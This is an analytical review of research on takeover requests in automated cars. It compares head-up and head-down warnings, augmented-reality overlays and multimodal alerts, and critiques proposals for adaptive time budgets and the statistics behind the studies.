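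Counting a miss as 7 seconds is somewhat arbitrary. If the driver did not respond, the car braked by itself shortly before the obstacle, for example 30 m before a construction site. At 30 km/h, a car covers only 58 m in 7 seconds, so if it also braked 30 m before obstacles in town, drivers there had about 3.4 seconds to press the button before their response counted as a miss. Some of them may have seen the warning but responded too late. Counting each miss as 4 seconds instead of 7 would halve the gap to about 0.3 seconds, but drivers still missed five times as many head-down warnings as head-up ones.

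Drivers probably missed the warnings because they had no reason to look at a black tablet, whereas they looked up at the road from time to time and could then see a head-up warning. Their gaze fits this explanation, since they looked at the head-up display longer and more often than at the head-down one. However, the head-up display was in the middle of the road view, so a driver looking straight ahead may have been counted as looking at the display. The gaze data also came from an ordinary camera, not the dedicated eye tracker that the researchers used in the companion experiment.

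The non-driving task made less difference. Drivers missed 11 requests while typing and 7 while searching for letters. They responded to the others in 2.84 seconds while typing and 2.53 seconds while searching, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect of the display did not differ significantly between the tasks (p = 0.79).

### Better steering but similar workload

To judge takeover quality, the researchers correlated each driver's path with an ideal path around the obstacle. The correlation was 0.20 higher after head-up warnings than after head-down warnings, and drivers also moved the steering wheel less. Both differences were significant. Missed requests cannot explain either difference, because the degrees of freedom show that the researchers excluded those requests from the driving data.

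A correlation measures whether the car moved sideways at the right points, but not whether it moved far enough. If the ideal path swings out by 3 m and the driver's path has the same shape but swings out by only 1 m, the correlation is 1, yet the car may still hit the obstacle. A driver who stops safely behind the obstacle may also score poorly. Gomaa and colleagues do not report how many cars hit something, which would have measured safety more directly.

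Overall workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.43), but four of its six ratings did. After head-up warnings, drivers reported less physical demand, time pressure and frustration, by 0.7 to 0.9 points each, and rated their own performance 0.9 points higher. On the standard questionnaire, a high performance rating means poor performance, but here it apparently meant good performance. If the researchers added these ratings to the total without reversing them, better performance would have counted as extra workload, hiding part of the head-up display's benefit.

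Asked which display they preferred, 86% of drivers chose the head-up one.

### Which drivers missed the head-down warnings

Gomaa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers into two groups based on 20 gaze measures, such as how long they looked at the road and how often they looked from the road to the tablet. In one group, the average look at the road was 1.2 seconds longer and the average look at the tablet was 1.3 seconds shorter than in the other.

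| | Longer looks at the road (14 drivers) | Longer looks at the tablet (15 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up requests missed | 1 of 56 | 2 of 60 |
| Head-down requests missed | 3 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Mean takeover time, head-up | 2.75 s | 2.45 s |
| Mean takeover time, head-down | 2.75 s | 2.81 s |

The choice of display made little difference to drivers who took longer looks at the road, but those who took longer looks at the tablet missed one in five head-down warnings. This suggests that a head-up warning helps most when a driver is absorbed in something else.

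The discussion section draws the opposite conclusion because it swaps the two groups. It describes the drivers with more misses as those who watched the road longer, and suggests switching to the head-up display when a driver is looking at the road. With the groups labelled correctly, the results support a head-up warning for a driver who is looking at the tablet.

Even with the right labels, the grouping is weak evidence. The researchers assessed it with the silhouette score, which for each driver is

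s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of the driver's own group and b the average distance to members of the other group. A score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups, and the average here was 0.224. Roughly speaking, a typical driver's gaze was only 22% closer to that of their own group than to that of the other. The groups also do not divide neatly into attentive and distracted drivers. Those who took longer looks at the tablet looked at the road more often, and they completed fewer of the tasks on the tablet.

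### Repeated takeovers and unmatched hazards

Each driver took over eight times, and these takeovers are not independent, because a driver who misses one head-down warning is more likely to miss the next. A standard comparison of two displays within 29 drivers would have 28 degrees of freedom for error. Gomaa and colleagues report 230, which would be expected if 232 different people had each taken over once. In the companion experiment with 37 drivers, they used the expected 36.

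This mistake can hide a real effect of the display by treating differences between drivers as random noise. It can also make an effect look more certain than it is by counting four similar responses from one driver as four separate pieces of evidence. The paper does not give the number of drivers who missed warnings, and four drivers who missed nearly every head-down warning could account for all 15 misses. The mistake is more serious for the gaze groups, because the reported difference in takeover time between them (p = 0.04) comes from groups of only 14 and 15 people.

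The two displays also did not warn of the same hazards. Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the hazards could have had a slight influence, but one of their own comparisons suggests that the influence could have been large. Takeover times differed by 1,583 ms between two requests that both announced a car crash on the head-up display, one in town and one in the country, although the average difference between town and country was only 490 ms. The statistics for this comparison also suggest that all 29 drivers received both crash warnings on the head-up display, so the experimenters apparently did not alternate the displays between drivers.

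If the hazards announced on the head-down display were harder, they could explain part of its disadvantage in takeover time and steering. They are less likely to explain unnoticed warnings, since the icon's visibility does not obviously depend on what is blocking the road. But drivers who responded slowly to a difficult hazard may also have been counted as missing the request. Showing each hazard on the head-up display to half of the drivers and on the head-down display to the other half would have separated the effect of the display from that of the hazard.

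### The same comparison with a sound

Shi and colleagues compared head-up and head-down displays, each paired with an audible takeover request. Thirty students aged 19 to 23 played Tetris on a smartphone in a simulated car travelling at 90 km/h. Seven seconds before the car reached a broken-down vehicle, they heard two beeps and saw an icon on the instrument panel or the windscreen. Takeover times were nearly the same, at 2.69 seconds with the instrument panel and 2.67 seconds with the head-up display, and peak acceleration and workload did not differ significantly.

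The beeps probably explain much of the contrast with Saarbrücken, because they prompted drivers to look up regardless of where the icon was. However, the instrument panel was also directly behind the steering wheel, closer to the road view than a tablet beside the wheel. Shi and colleagues also measured the time to the first deliberate steering or braking, not to a button press. Determining how much the sound contributed would require testing the same two displays with and without it.

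The head-up display affected where drivers looked. In the 7 seconds after the request, they spent 7.6% of the time looking at the head-up icon, compared with 4.8% for the icon on the instrument panel. With the head-up icon, they spent less time looking at the broken-down vehicle, 16.7% compared with 21.7%, a difference of about a third of a second. Shi and colleagues see this as a sign of attention tunnelling. The shift in gaze did not measurably harm the takeover, but it is evidence against the assumption that a warning in the forward view automatically directs attention to the hazard.

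The experiment also tested strips of coloured lights at the edges of the driver's view, which drivers hardly looked at directly. With the lights, drivers began taking over after 2.45 seconds, sooner than with either icon. The advantage was clear only when the lights also showed which lane was safe, so part of the benefit came from that information.

A broader review of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, links head-up displays to 14.8% shorter takeover times, or 0.4 seconds for a typical takeover of 2.7 seconds. However, it also links urgent requests to 36.7% longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster when a situation is urgent. The review's estimates may therefore partly reflect other differences between the studies. Sekadakis and Yannis also found that shorter takeover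 times went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes, so a faster response alone is not a reason to prefer a display.

These results do not show which display gives drivers better situational awareness. Gomaa et al. and Shi et al. both recorded where drivers looked, but neither team asked them what was around the car. A driver who looks at the obstacle for a third of a second less may have understood the situation sooner or missed something.

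### Faster in town, perhaps slower in the country

In the Saarbrücken experiment, the effect of the display on takeover time depended on the type of road. In town, drivers responded 752 ms sooner to head-up warnings than to head-down ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 169 to 1,335 ms. On country roads, they responded 420 ms later to head-up warnings, but the interval runs from 1,003 ms later to 163 ms sooner. Gomaa and colleagues rightly treat the country result as non-significant, although the p-value they print for it (0.04) would normally indicate significance.

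These figures apparently exclude missed requests, although the text describes them as including misses, counted as 7 seconds each. With equal numbers of requests in town and country, the two differences should average to the head-up display's overall advantage. Their average is (752 − 420) / 2 = 166 ms, which is close to the 186 ms advantage without misses and far from the 618 ms advantage with them.

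Leaving out the misses favours the head-down display. Drivers missed seven requests on country roads, and at least four of these must have been head-down, because drivers missed only three head-up requests in the whole experiment. If each driver had two requests per display on each type of road, counting each of the seven misses as 7 seconds would reduce the head-down advantage on country roads from 420 ms to about 320 ms or less. The advantage could disappear, depending on how the misses were divided between the displays.

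The reductions in time pressure and physical demand were about twice as large in town as in the experiment overall, which implies almost no reduction on country roads. The steering results are less clear. The head-up display reduced steering-wheel movement significantly only in town, but its effect on how closely drivers followed the ideal path did not differ significantly between the two road types (p = 0.42).

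### The advice to use head-down warnings in emergencies

Gomaa and colleagues begin their guidelines by recommending the head-up display as the default, but later in the same section they suggest defaulting to the head-down display "for faster reaction". They advise using the head-down display in critical situations, where speed matters most, and the head-up display for non-critical requests, where they prioritize driving quality. The abstract recommends head-down displays specifically for hazards in low-complexity environments.

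The evidence against this advice is strongest in low-complexity environments, which in this experiment were the town streets. Drivers there responded significantly sooner to head-up warnings, by 752 ms, in which time a car at 30 km/h travels about 6 m. The result closest to supporting head-down warnings came from the country roads, which the researchers classed as complex, but it was not significant.

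The data also don't show whether the head-up display is more useful in calm handovers than in emergencies, because the researchers never compared the two displays in a handover without a hazard. Every request in the Display Type Study concerned a hazard, and the companion experiment showed every visual warning on the simulator screen.

The paper's conclusion combines the two experiments, recommending a head-up display and 12 seconds for complex surroundings without hazards, and a head-down display and 8 seconds for simpler surroundings with hazards. But a town street is complex in the experiment on time budgets and simple in the experiment on displays, so a designer would not know which recommendation applies in town.

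Shi and colleagues found that the head-up icon drew some attention away from the obstacle, which is a reasonable argument for keeping warnings out of the forward view in an emergency. A head-down warning might be better for a driver who has already heard an alarm and looked up. The Saarbrücken experiment did not test this, because its drivers apparently had no alarm and had to notice the warning by sight. For silent warnings, a possible gain of 0.4 seconds on country roads equals about 8 m of travel at 70 km/h, whereas a driver who misses the request loses the whole 7-second budget, or 136 m.

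## Experiments with augmented-reality and other new head-up displays

Besides showing dashboard icons closer to the driver's view of the road, a head-up display can colour the free lane green or draw a box around a pedestrian. In the Saarbrücken comparison of head-up and head-down warnings, only the warning's location varied. Other experiments have varied what the warning shows, often using augmented-reality displays, whose graphics seem to lie on the road or surround a particular car. Some of these graphics help drivers respond sooner or make better decisions, but there is less evidence that they help drivers understand the traffic better.

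### Coloured lanes in the Safe-D study

Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, tested two such displays for Safe-D, a US university centre for transport safety. Twenty-one people aged 22 to 44 wore a virtual-reality headset and rode in the centre lane of a simulated highway at 55 mph (89 km/h). They kept their hands on the wheel while counting letters on a screen in the centre console. Five seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle, they heard a tone and saw one of three displays: a plain dashboard icon, an overlay that coloured the safe lanes ahead green and the unsafe ones red, or a small bird's-eye view of lane availability at a fixed place in their forward view.

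| | Dashboard icon | Bird's-eye view (head-up) | Coloured lanes (head-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first response | 2.03 s | 1.74 s | 1.60 s |
| Mean minimum time to collision | 2.06 s | 2.33 s | 2.51 s |
| Mean situational awareness score | 78.7% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| Median preference (out of 10) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Drivers responded significantly sooner with either head-up display than with the icon. The coloured lanes saved 0.42 seconds, or about 10 m of travel. The two head-up displays did not differ significantly in response time or time to collision, and the differences in awareness were not significant either (p = 0.13).

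The larger time to collision that Greatbatch and colleagues count as better takeover performance mostly reflects faster responses. They measured the minimum time to collision before the driver braked or changed lane, so a driver who acts 0.4 seconds sooner gains about 0.4 seconds. The two gains match closely. The coloured lanes increased time to collision by 0.45 seconds and shortened response time by 0.42 seconds, while the bird's-eye view changed them by 0.27 and 0.29 seconds.

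Drivers chose the correct action in 84% of drives, with no significant difference between displays. The comparison was very imprecise, with estimated odds ratios of about 8 and confidence intervals from just under 1 to above 70, so a large benefit is possible but not established.

### Responding sooner without knowing more

If an augmented-reality display marks the left lane green to show that it is free, a driver can steer into it without knowing that there is a car in the right-hand blind spot and another one behind. The driver would then respond sooner and avoid the obstacle, but would answer questions about the surrounding cars no better than without the display. This is fine as long as the display is right, but if the car's sensors miss a motorcycle in the green lane, the driver may steer into the motorcycle.

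The content of the Safe-D displays probably mattered more than their position, since Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in takeover time when they moved a plain icon from the instrument panel to the windscreen. The Safe-D experiment cannot confirm this, because its head-up displays differed from the icon in both position and content. Testing a bird's-eye view on the dashboard would have separated the two effects.

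In some drives, a voice said "Turn left" or "Turn right" after the tone. Drivers responded no faster than with the tone alone (p = 0.78), which seems to suggest that telling them where to go does not speed up their response. However, many drivers had probably begun to respond before the voice finished.

The experiment may also have missed a real gain in awareness. Greatbatch and colleagues averaged five scores, two of which concerned the alert itself (which signals it had used and what they meant), so a driver who learned more about the traffic would have raised only some of these scores. Scores were high even with the icon, perhaps because the other cars started from the same positions in every drive. The pandemic stopped data collection early, and the analysis of awareness included only 19 drivers. The screen also went black once drivers had reacted, so those who reacted sooner had less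 time to look around, but they still scored at least as well.

A follow-up study, *Takeover Required! Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays' Ability to Increase Driver Situation Awareness* (Greatbatch, 2023), used simulated city roads. Greatbatch first interviewed experts about what drivers need to know, then designed alerts that pointed out cyclists, pedestrians and crossing vehicles. Drivers had better awareness and took over better with the head-up versions. Awareness may have improved this time because the alerts directed attention to road users rather than to a free lane, but the roads and hazards had also changed.

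### Marking the obstacle or the way past it

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, isolated the effect of display content by giving all drivers the same alert, a vibration in the seat. Twenty-five people played a tablet game while a simulated car travelled at 110 km/h towards a vehicle doing 58 km/h. The request came 12 seconds before the car would have hit the vehicle, as a group of faster cars approached in the left lane. Drivers had room to overtake if the group was 165 m behind, but had to brake and let it pass if it was 50 m behind.

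Besides the vibration, drivers saw one of the following:

- no graphics
- a blue sphere around the slow vehicle
- a "carpet", which was a green surface on a free left lane or a red barrier beside an occupied one
- an arrow, green and pointing left for a lane change or red and pointing backwards for braking

Drivers did not look at the windscreen or put their hands on the wheel sooner with any of the graphics. But they decided correctly more often with the carpet and the arrow, and when the lane was free, they changed lane sooner with either than with no graphics. This fits the Safe-D result, because drivers in that study already had their hands on the wheel, so their response times mainly reflected how long they took to decide.

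When drivers had room to overtake, they braked unnecessarily more often with the sphere than with no graphics. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that its meaning was unclear or that drivers took it as a sign of danger. The sphere also gave them little new information, since they could already see the slow vehicle ahead and needed to know what was behind them.

Marking other road users may help more when the danger is less obvious. Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, showed 18 young drivers eight-second dashcam clips with one of three head-up displays added. There was no takeover request, and participants pressed a key or clicked the mouse when they thought they should take over. They then answered questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what would happen next. Averaging the published figures for men and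 women and for simple and complex scenes gives these results:

| Content of the head-up display | Correct answers | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple drawing of the lane lines and the driver's own car | 67% | 0.81 s |
| Miniature model of the surrounding traffic | 46% | 1.28 s |
| Graphics on the real lanes and road users | 86% | 0.75 s |

The miniature model showed more than the simple drawing but led to worse awareness, especially in complex scenes, where only about 24% of participants' answers were correct. Participants had to match each model car to a real one, which isn't necessary when graphics are placed on the real cars. Zhou and colleagues think that judging the traffic from the model took extra mental effort.

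The participants were already watching the screen, and only six saw each combination of display and scene. The degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated each person's three responses as if they came from three people. The experiment supports testing graphics overlaid on road users in real takeovers, but it does not show that these graphics restore awareness after a non-driving task.

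### All at once or in stages

Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, varied how the display presented the same content. Twenty-one drivers aged 20 to 30 watched videos of a car approaching a breakdown or roadworks, with 7 seconds between the takeover request and a possible collision. The display showed the request, the reason for it and a recommended manoeuvre, with a line on the road marking the path to follow.

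In half of the videos, the takeover request, the reason for it and the recommended manoeuvre all appeared immediately. In the other half, the request came first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the manoeuvre after 3 seconds. The graphics were either still or animated with pulsing icons and a flowing path.

| Display | Time to first look at the information | Understanding of the car's intentions (1–7) |
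|---|---|---|
| Still, all at once | 1.48 s | 4.99 |
| Still, in stages | 0.28 s | 5.47 |
| Moving, all at once | 0.93 s | 5.22 |
| Moving, in stages | 0.92 s | 5.25 |

Still graphics shown in stages performed best. With moving graphics, staging made no significant difference to either measure. Across still and moving graphics, viewers looked at the information about half as often when it was shown in stages (3.2 times, compared with 6.5), and their gaze was more concentrated. They also rated the staged displays as more usable. Chen and colleagues note that viewers may have looked less often because there was less to look at for the first 3 seconds.

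The time to the first look is also hard to interpret. Looks at the path drawn on the road did not count, although the all-at-once display showed that path from the start. A viewer who first followed it to the free lane would have been recorded as slow, even though looking there might help a driver in a takeover. One item on the comprehension scale was about whether the order of the information matched the viewer's own thinking, which may have favoured the staged version.

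The viewers did not have to take over, and this limitation matters most when judging the timing of the display. Drivers in the Safe-D study responded after 1.6 to 2.0 seconds on average, so many drivers like them would already be steering or braking when the staged display showed the recommended manoeuvre. Staging may suit a calm handover with a long time budget better than the 7-second emergency in these videos.

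### Graphics that hide or distract from hazards

Graphics in the forward view can cover a pedestrian, hold the driver's attention, or lead the driver to assume that anything unmarked is harmless. In *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving*, Chen, Song and Wang (2023) are concerned that a display may not recognise an unpredictable hazard in time to mark it, and that drivers may then overlook it.

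*The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* describes a laboratory experiment in which two visual tasks in the same space interfered with each other, which gives some reason for concern about these displays. Participants had to report in every trial whether an extra shape had appeared, so they were looking out for it. Drivers get no such prompt, so the interference would probably be worse on the road.

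Some evidence also comes from driving. Chen, Li and Chen cite an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which some drivers kept looking at the graphics in an emergency instead of at the hazard. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, drivers who had to brake turned their heads to the side less with the arrow than with no graphics. They may have been staring at the arrow, or may have trusted it and seen no need to check the left lane. The display was always correct, so the experiment did not test how drivers would respond to a wrong one.

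*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported a more reassuring result from a test with unmarked hazards. In the study, 48 drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car that sometimes failed to detect a hazard and gave no warning. Depending on the group, drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, both, or neither. When the car failed, the hazard had no box or the path ran straight into it.

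Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their own awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers who saw no graphics, and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path. The highest possible score was 7, and the overall average was 5.2. The path raised trust by 16 points out of 100 on its own and by 21 with the boxes, but it did not significantly raise awareness, which is a concern when the car is about to fail.

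Drivers did not step in on 32 of 218 recorded occasions, and display type had no significant effect of its own on whether they stepped in. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. These drivers were also watching the road and had practised with one such failure, so they could learn to treat a missing box as a warning. A Level 3 driver looking up from a film would have little chance to notice that an object had no box.

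*Impact of AR Head-Up Displays on Driver Performance and Safety* argues that augmented-reality graphics aligned with real objects make drivers less likely to overlook what is in front of them, because drivers don't have to shift their gaze. In a test on public roads, Hansols, Hermann and Brunnström, in *Perceptual and Safety Aspects of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Cars*, found that Volvo drivers kept their eyes on the road more with augmented-reality navigation than with a conventional head-up display. But when the graphics appear on the road, drivers can be looking at the road while attending only to the graphics, so the finding does not show that they overlook less.

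Designers can limit the risk by showing less, and the lower awareness ratings for boxes plus path support this. The right amount of information may depend on the driver. Xie and Yuan, in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, recommend that displays for experienced drivers focus on what is around the car and what it means. Designers can also keep the middle of the view clear. The design in *ARHUD design for dynamic spatial information presentation* puts markers for blind-spot hazards at the edges of the windscreen.

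Graphics can also disappear once they no longer apply. Eriksson and colleagues removed theirs when the car crossed into the next lane, and withdrew the green carpet and arrow if the approaching cars came within 2 seconds. This seems sensible, since an outdated green carpet would be dangerous, but they did not measure the benefit of removal by testing a version that stayed on.

### Showing the non-driving task on the windscreen

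Another approach is to show the driver's film or email on the head-up display. Drivers would then already be facing the road before a takeover request, and the car could clear the windscreen as soon as it issued one. They would also have no tablet to put down, which could save useful time because holding a device slows takeovers. However, the film may cover the hazard the driver has to notice.

In 2020, Li and colleagues compared ways of displaying the non-driving task and tracked drivers' eye movements during the takeover. Later researchers have studied how to draw drivers' attention back from a task shown in their forward view. Seeing Machines' *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving* compared three ways of showing how confident the automation was in handling the situation, one of them a bar that was always visible. Drivers saw these indicators in a simulator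 while watching entertaining videos on a head-up display. The comparison can show which indicator works best, but not whether the video should be on the windscreen at all.

In an experiment described in Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's *University of Glasgow research to improve self-driving car safety with AR technology*, participants watched 40 clips of real road situations while doing tasks on either a tablet or an augmented-reality display that overlaid the tasks on the road scene. Watching clips leaves out the physical part of a takeover, including the time needed to put a tablet away, where a head-up display has its clearest advantage.

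Gomaa and colleagues also came close to testing whether display position affects situational awareness. In their experiment on time budgets, drivers did one task on a tablet and another on the screen that showed the road. The tasks also differed, so any difference in results would have been ambiguous. A better test would show the same film in both places and ask drivers about the traffic a few seconds after the takeover request.

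### Sound and vibration

Drivers respond faster to sound and vibration than to visual requests because these signals reach them wherever they are looking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest another reason: driving already takes up so much of drivers' vision. Drivers respond slightly faster still when sound and vibration are combined. The seat in Eriksson and colleagues' experiment had 48 small motors, which gave three short pulses within a second.

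Vibration conveys complicated information poorly, though. It can prompt a driver to look up, but it can't easily convey that the left lane is free until four fast cars arrive. Eriksson and colleagues therefore recommend sound or vibration to get the driver's attention, and graphics or speech to explain the situation. Their results fit this recommendation, since the graphics improved drivers' decisions but not their first reactions.

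Spoken steering directions did not make the Safe-D drivers measurably faster or more aware, but the drivers preferred them to a plain tone, with median ratings of 9 and 7 out of 10 respectively. Chen, Li and Chen add that the benefits of sound and touch have varied between studies and between measures such as response time and vehicle control. Some drivers cannot hear sound alerts, which is a good reason to pair them with vibration.

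## The Delft proposal for time budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed time budget of 7 seconds is more than a quick driver needs and may be too little for a slow one. Liang, Calvert and van Lint, of Delft University of Technology, propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will take in a particular situation, and then add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

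With a buffer of 6 seconds, a driver predicted to respond in 2 seconds would get 8 seconds, and one predicted to take 5 seconds would get 11. The evidence so far shows mainly that drivers want more than 7 seconds, but not yet that a car can identify which drivers need the extra time.

### Planned buffers and time left

The takeover buffer gives the driver time to brake or change lane and allows for errors in the predicted response time. Liang and colleagues stress that designers set the buffer before the request, whereas researchers calculate the time left after the driver has responded. If a car predicts that the driver will respond in 3 seconds and adds a 5-second buffer, the time budget is 8 seconds. A driver who responds after 1.5 seconds then has 6.5 seconds left, and one who responds after 6 seconds has 2.

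If the driver with 6.5 seconds left drives better, the reason may be the extra time, but it may also be that the driver was more alert or faced an easier situation. To find out whether a longer buffer helps, researchers have to vary it themselves. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that used buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit.

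### Where the 6-second buffer comes from

In their 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues list time budgets, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, that a sample of earlier experimenters recommended. Ten of these experiments also have usable takeover times, with a mean of 2.65 seconds. Subtracting each takeover time from the recommended budget leaves a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

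This average largely reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. Eight of the ten teams recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, and two of those eight had tested only one budget. One experiment, which led to a recommendation of 15 seconds, contributes a buffer of 11.9 seconds, and without it the average falls to 5.3 seconds.

Liang and colleagues also infer from the list that drivers prefer longer buffers when their takeover times are longer. But the correlation across the ten experiments is only 0.23, and it disappears when the 15-second recommendation is excluded.

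### What an average hides

A mean takeover time hides slow drivers, such as those who took up to 25.7 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's calm handovers. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of their natural logarithms). The mean is then 2.8 seconds, but one driver in a hundred needs more than

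2.5 × e^(2.33 × 0.5) ≈ 8 seconds.

| Time budget (invented example) | Drivers who have not responded when it ends | Drivers with less than 4 s left, including those |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | about 40% | 100% |
| 7 s | 2% | 36% |
| 8.8 s (the mean plus 6 s) | 0.6% | 10% |
| 12 s | 0.1% | 1% |

With a budget of the mean plus 6 seconds, one driver in ten would be left with less than the 4 seconds that Li and colleagues found necessary. To leave 99 drivers in 100 at least 4 seconds, the budget would have to be 12 seconds, which Gomaa and colleagues recommend for complex surroundings. The median driver would then have 9.5 seconds to spare. If such long notice has drawbacks, it makes sense to reserve it for the drivers who need it.

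### Whether long notice does harm

Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U. As the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, outcomes improve, peak and then slowly worsen. The curve is qualitative, and "outcome" combines safety, comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to stay high after the peak.

Liang and colleagues give three reasons for the decline: drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, they may become less alert, and an early handover is inefficient. The inefficiency is clear, since a car at 100 km/h that gives 30 seconds' notice instead of 10 may hand over up to 556 m sooner than necessary. The other two reasons need evidence, and the review contains little. For false alarms, Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts, who tested only 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7. For harm to the driver's experience, they cite Gold and colleagues,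 whose longest budget was also 7 seconds, and the meta-analysis of 129 studies, which measured how fast drivers took over but not how well.

Tanshi and Söffker describe more relevant evidence from an earlier experiment with an 8-second budget. Drivers put off responding in simple situations, such as approaching a stationary car at 70 km/h. But a driver who can see there is time to spare may wait without driving any worse afterwards.

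Other results suggest that the peak, if there is one, lies well beyond 7 seconds. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, and their drivers took over more safely with at least 10 seconds than with less. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites Tan and Zhang's finding that situational awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. It also cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds but most safely with 7, so the best budget depends partly on which result a researcher wants to improve.

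### What 57 drivers asked for

To choose a buffer, Liang and colleagues ran a simulator experiment in 2025 with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. As in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, each driver faced nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic densities and three levels of memory load. Every request came 7 seconds before a crash scene. Afterwards, drivers rated their satisfaction and their fear of an accident. They also moved a slider between −10 and +10 seconds to show how much less or more time they wanted.

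All the drivers avoided the crash scene. Denser traffic worsened all six measures: satisfaction, perceived risk, drivers' sense of having enough time, minimum time to collision, hardest braking and largest steering angle. A harder memory task lowered satisfaction, raised perceived risk and shortened the minimum time to collision, but did not significantly change braking, steering or the sense of having enough time. These results give more support for adapting the time budget to traffic than to the mental load of the non-driving task.

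In the study by Liang and colleagues, every driver had 7 seconds, and the "buffer" was the time left after the driver responded. A 6-second buffer therefore meant a response after 1 second. Liang and colleagues report that most measures levelled off with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. This shows that the fastest responders did best, though some of them may have been fast because the road was empty. It cannot show that further time is useless, because nobody had more than 7 seconds. Even the drivers with the most time left wanted more on average.

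Liang and colleagues therefore based their proposed buffer on the slider. For each driver, they started with the 7 seconds, added the extra time the driver wanted, and subtracted the takeover time. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds for fast responders and 5.30 seconds for slower ones, the reverse of the pattern they inferred in their review. Their rule adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

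The rule has an odd result at the boundary. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver with a prediction of 3.1 gets only 8.40. Liang and colleagues also fitted a line to the drivers' preferences, which avoids the jump:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14.

It gives 8.7 seconds for a takeover time of 3.0 seconds and 8.8 for 3.1.

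The rule's mean error in matching the budgets drivers said they wanted was 13% lower than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But Liang and colleagues apparently tested the rule on the same preferences they had derived it from. The rule also gives practically everyone more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done nearly as well. The researchers acknowledge that none of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget.

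### How well a car can predict takeover time

The other part of the sum is the driver's predicted takeover time. To predict it, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, trained a machine-learning model on 479 takeovers. The drivers and the design match those of the buffer experiment, so the two papers probably use data from the same drives.

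| Information given to the model | Mean error | Variation in takeover time explained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics, such as age, trust and driving style | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

Drivers rated their spare capacity (capability minus demand) only after taking over, so a car could not use those ratings to set the time budget. It could use only the driver characteristics, which explained almost nothing.

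Liang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.98 between the level of spare capacity and the average takeover time at that level. Averages can fit a line closely even when individual times vary widely, and a car has to predict individual takeovers. For those, the predicted and actual times correlated at only about 0.4.

In the invented example, suppose the car's predictions explained 14% of the variation in the logarithms of takeover times. The spread of these logarithms would fall from 0.50 to 0.46, and the time needed to cover 99 in 100 responses by a typical driver would fall from 8.0 to 7.4 seconds. With predictions this weak, the car would still have to allow time for a slow response from almost every driver.

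A car may not need an exact prediction if it can recognise the slowest drivers. The DeepTake model classified takeover times as under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds or over 7 seconds with 93% accuracy, and Kim and Jo (2026), in *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, also set out to predict which drivers will have long takeover times. Such models need data on the driver's state. In the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and predicting drivers takeover readiness and supporting takeover transitions*, predictions worked best with 9 to 14 seconds of physiological data from before the takeover. Skin conductance was the most useful measure, followed by heart rate. Drivers may not want to wear skin sensors, and a camera cannot easily replace them.

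Drivers sometimes take longer to take over than they need to. In *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*, drivers generally took longer when they found the task demanding, but those who found it easy and felt very capable also took considerably longer. A car that treated this second group as slow would give them even more time. Drivers also respond later when they have a longer budget, so the takeover time in the formula depends partly on the budget that the formula produces. This effect is probably small, since 8 extra seconds of budget delayed the Saarbrücken drivers by only 1 second.

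### Tanshi and Söffker's formula

Tanshi and Söffker calculate the time budget mainly from features of the road scene. They first tested 83 drivers (mean age 26) in three situations: a stationary car ahead at 130 km/h, a right turn at 80 km/h and a motorway exit at 50 km/h. One group always had 7 seconds. The other two groups had 5 or 6 seconds if the situation came up on their first drive and 4 seconds if it came up later. One of these two also saw head-up images of the hazard.

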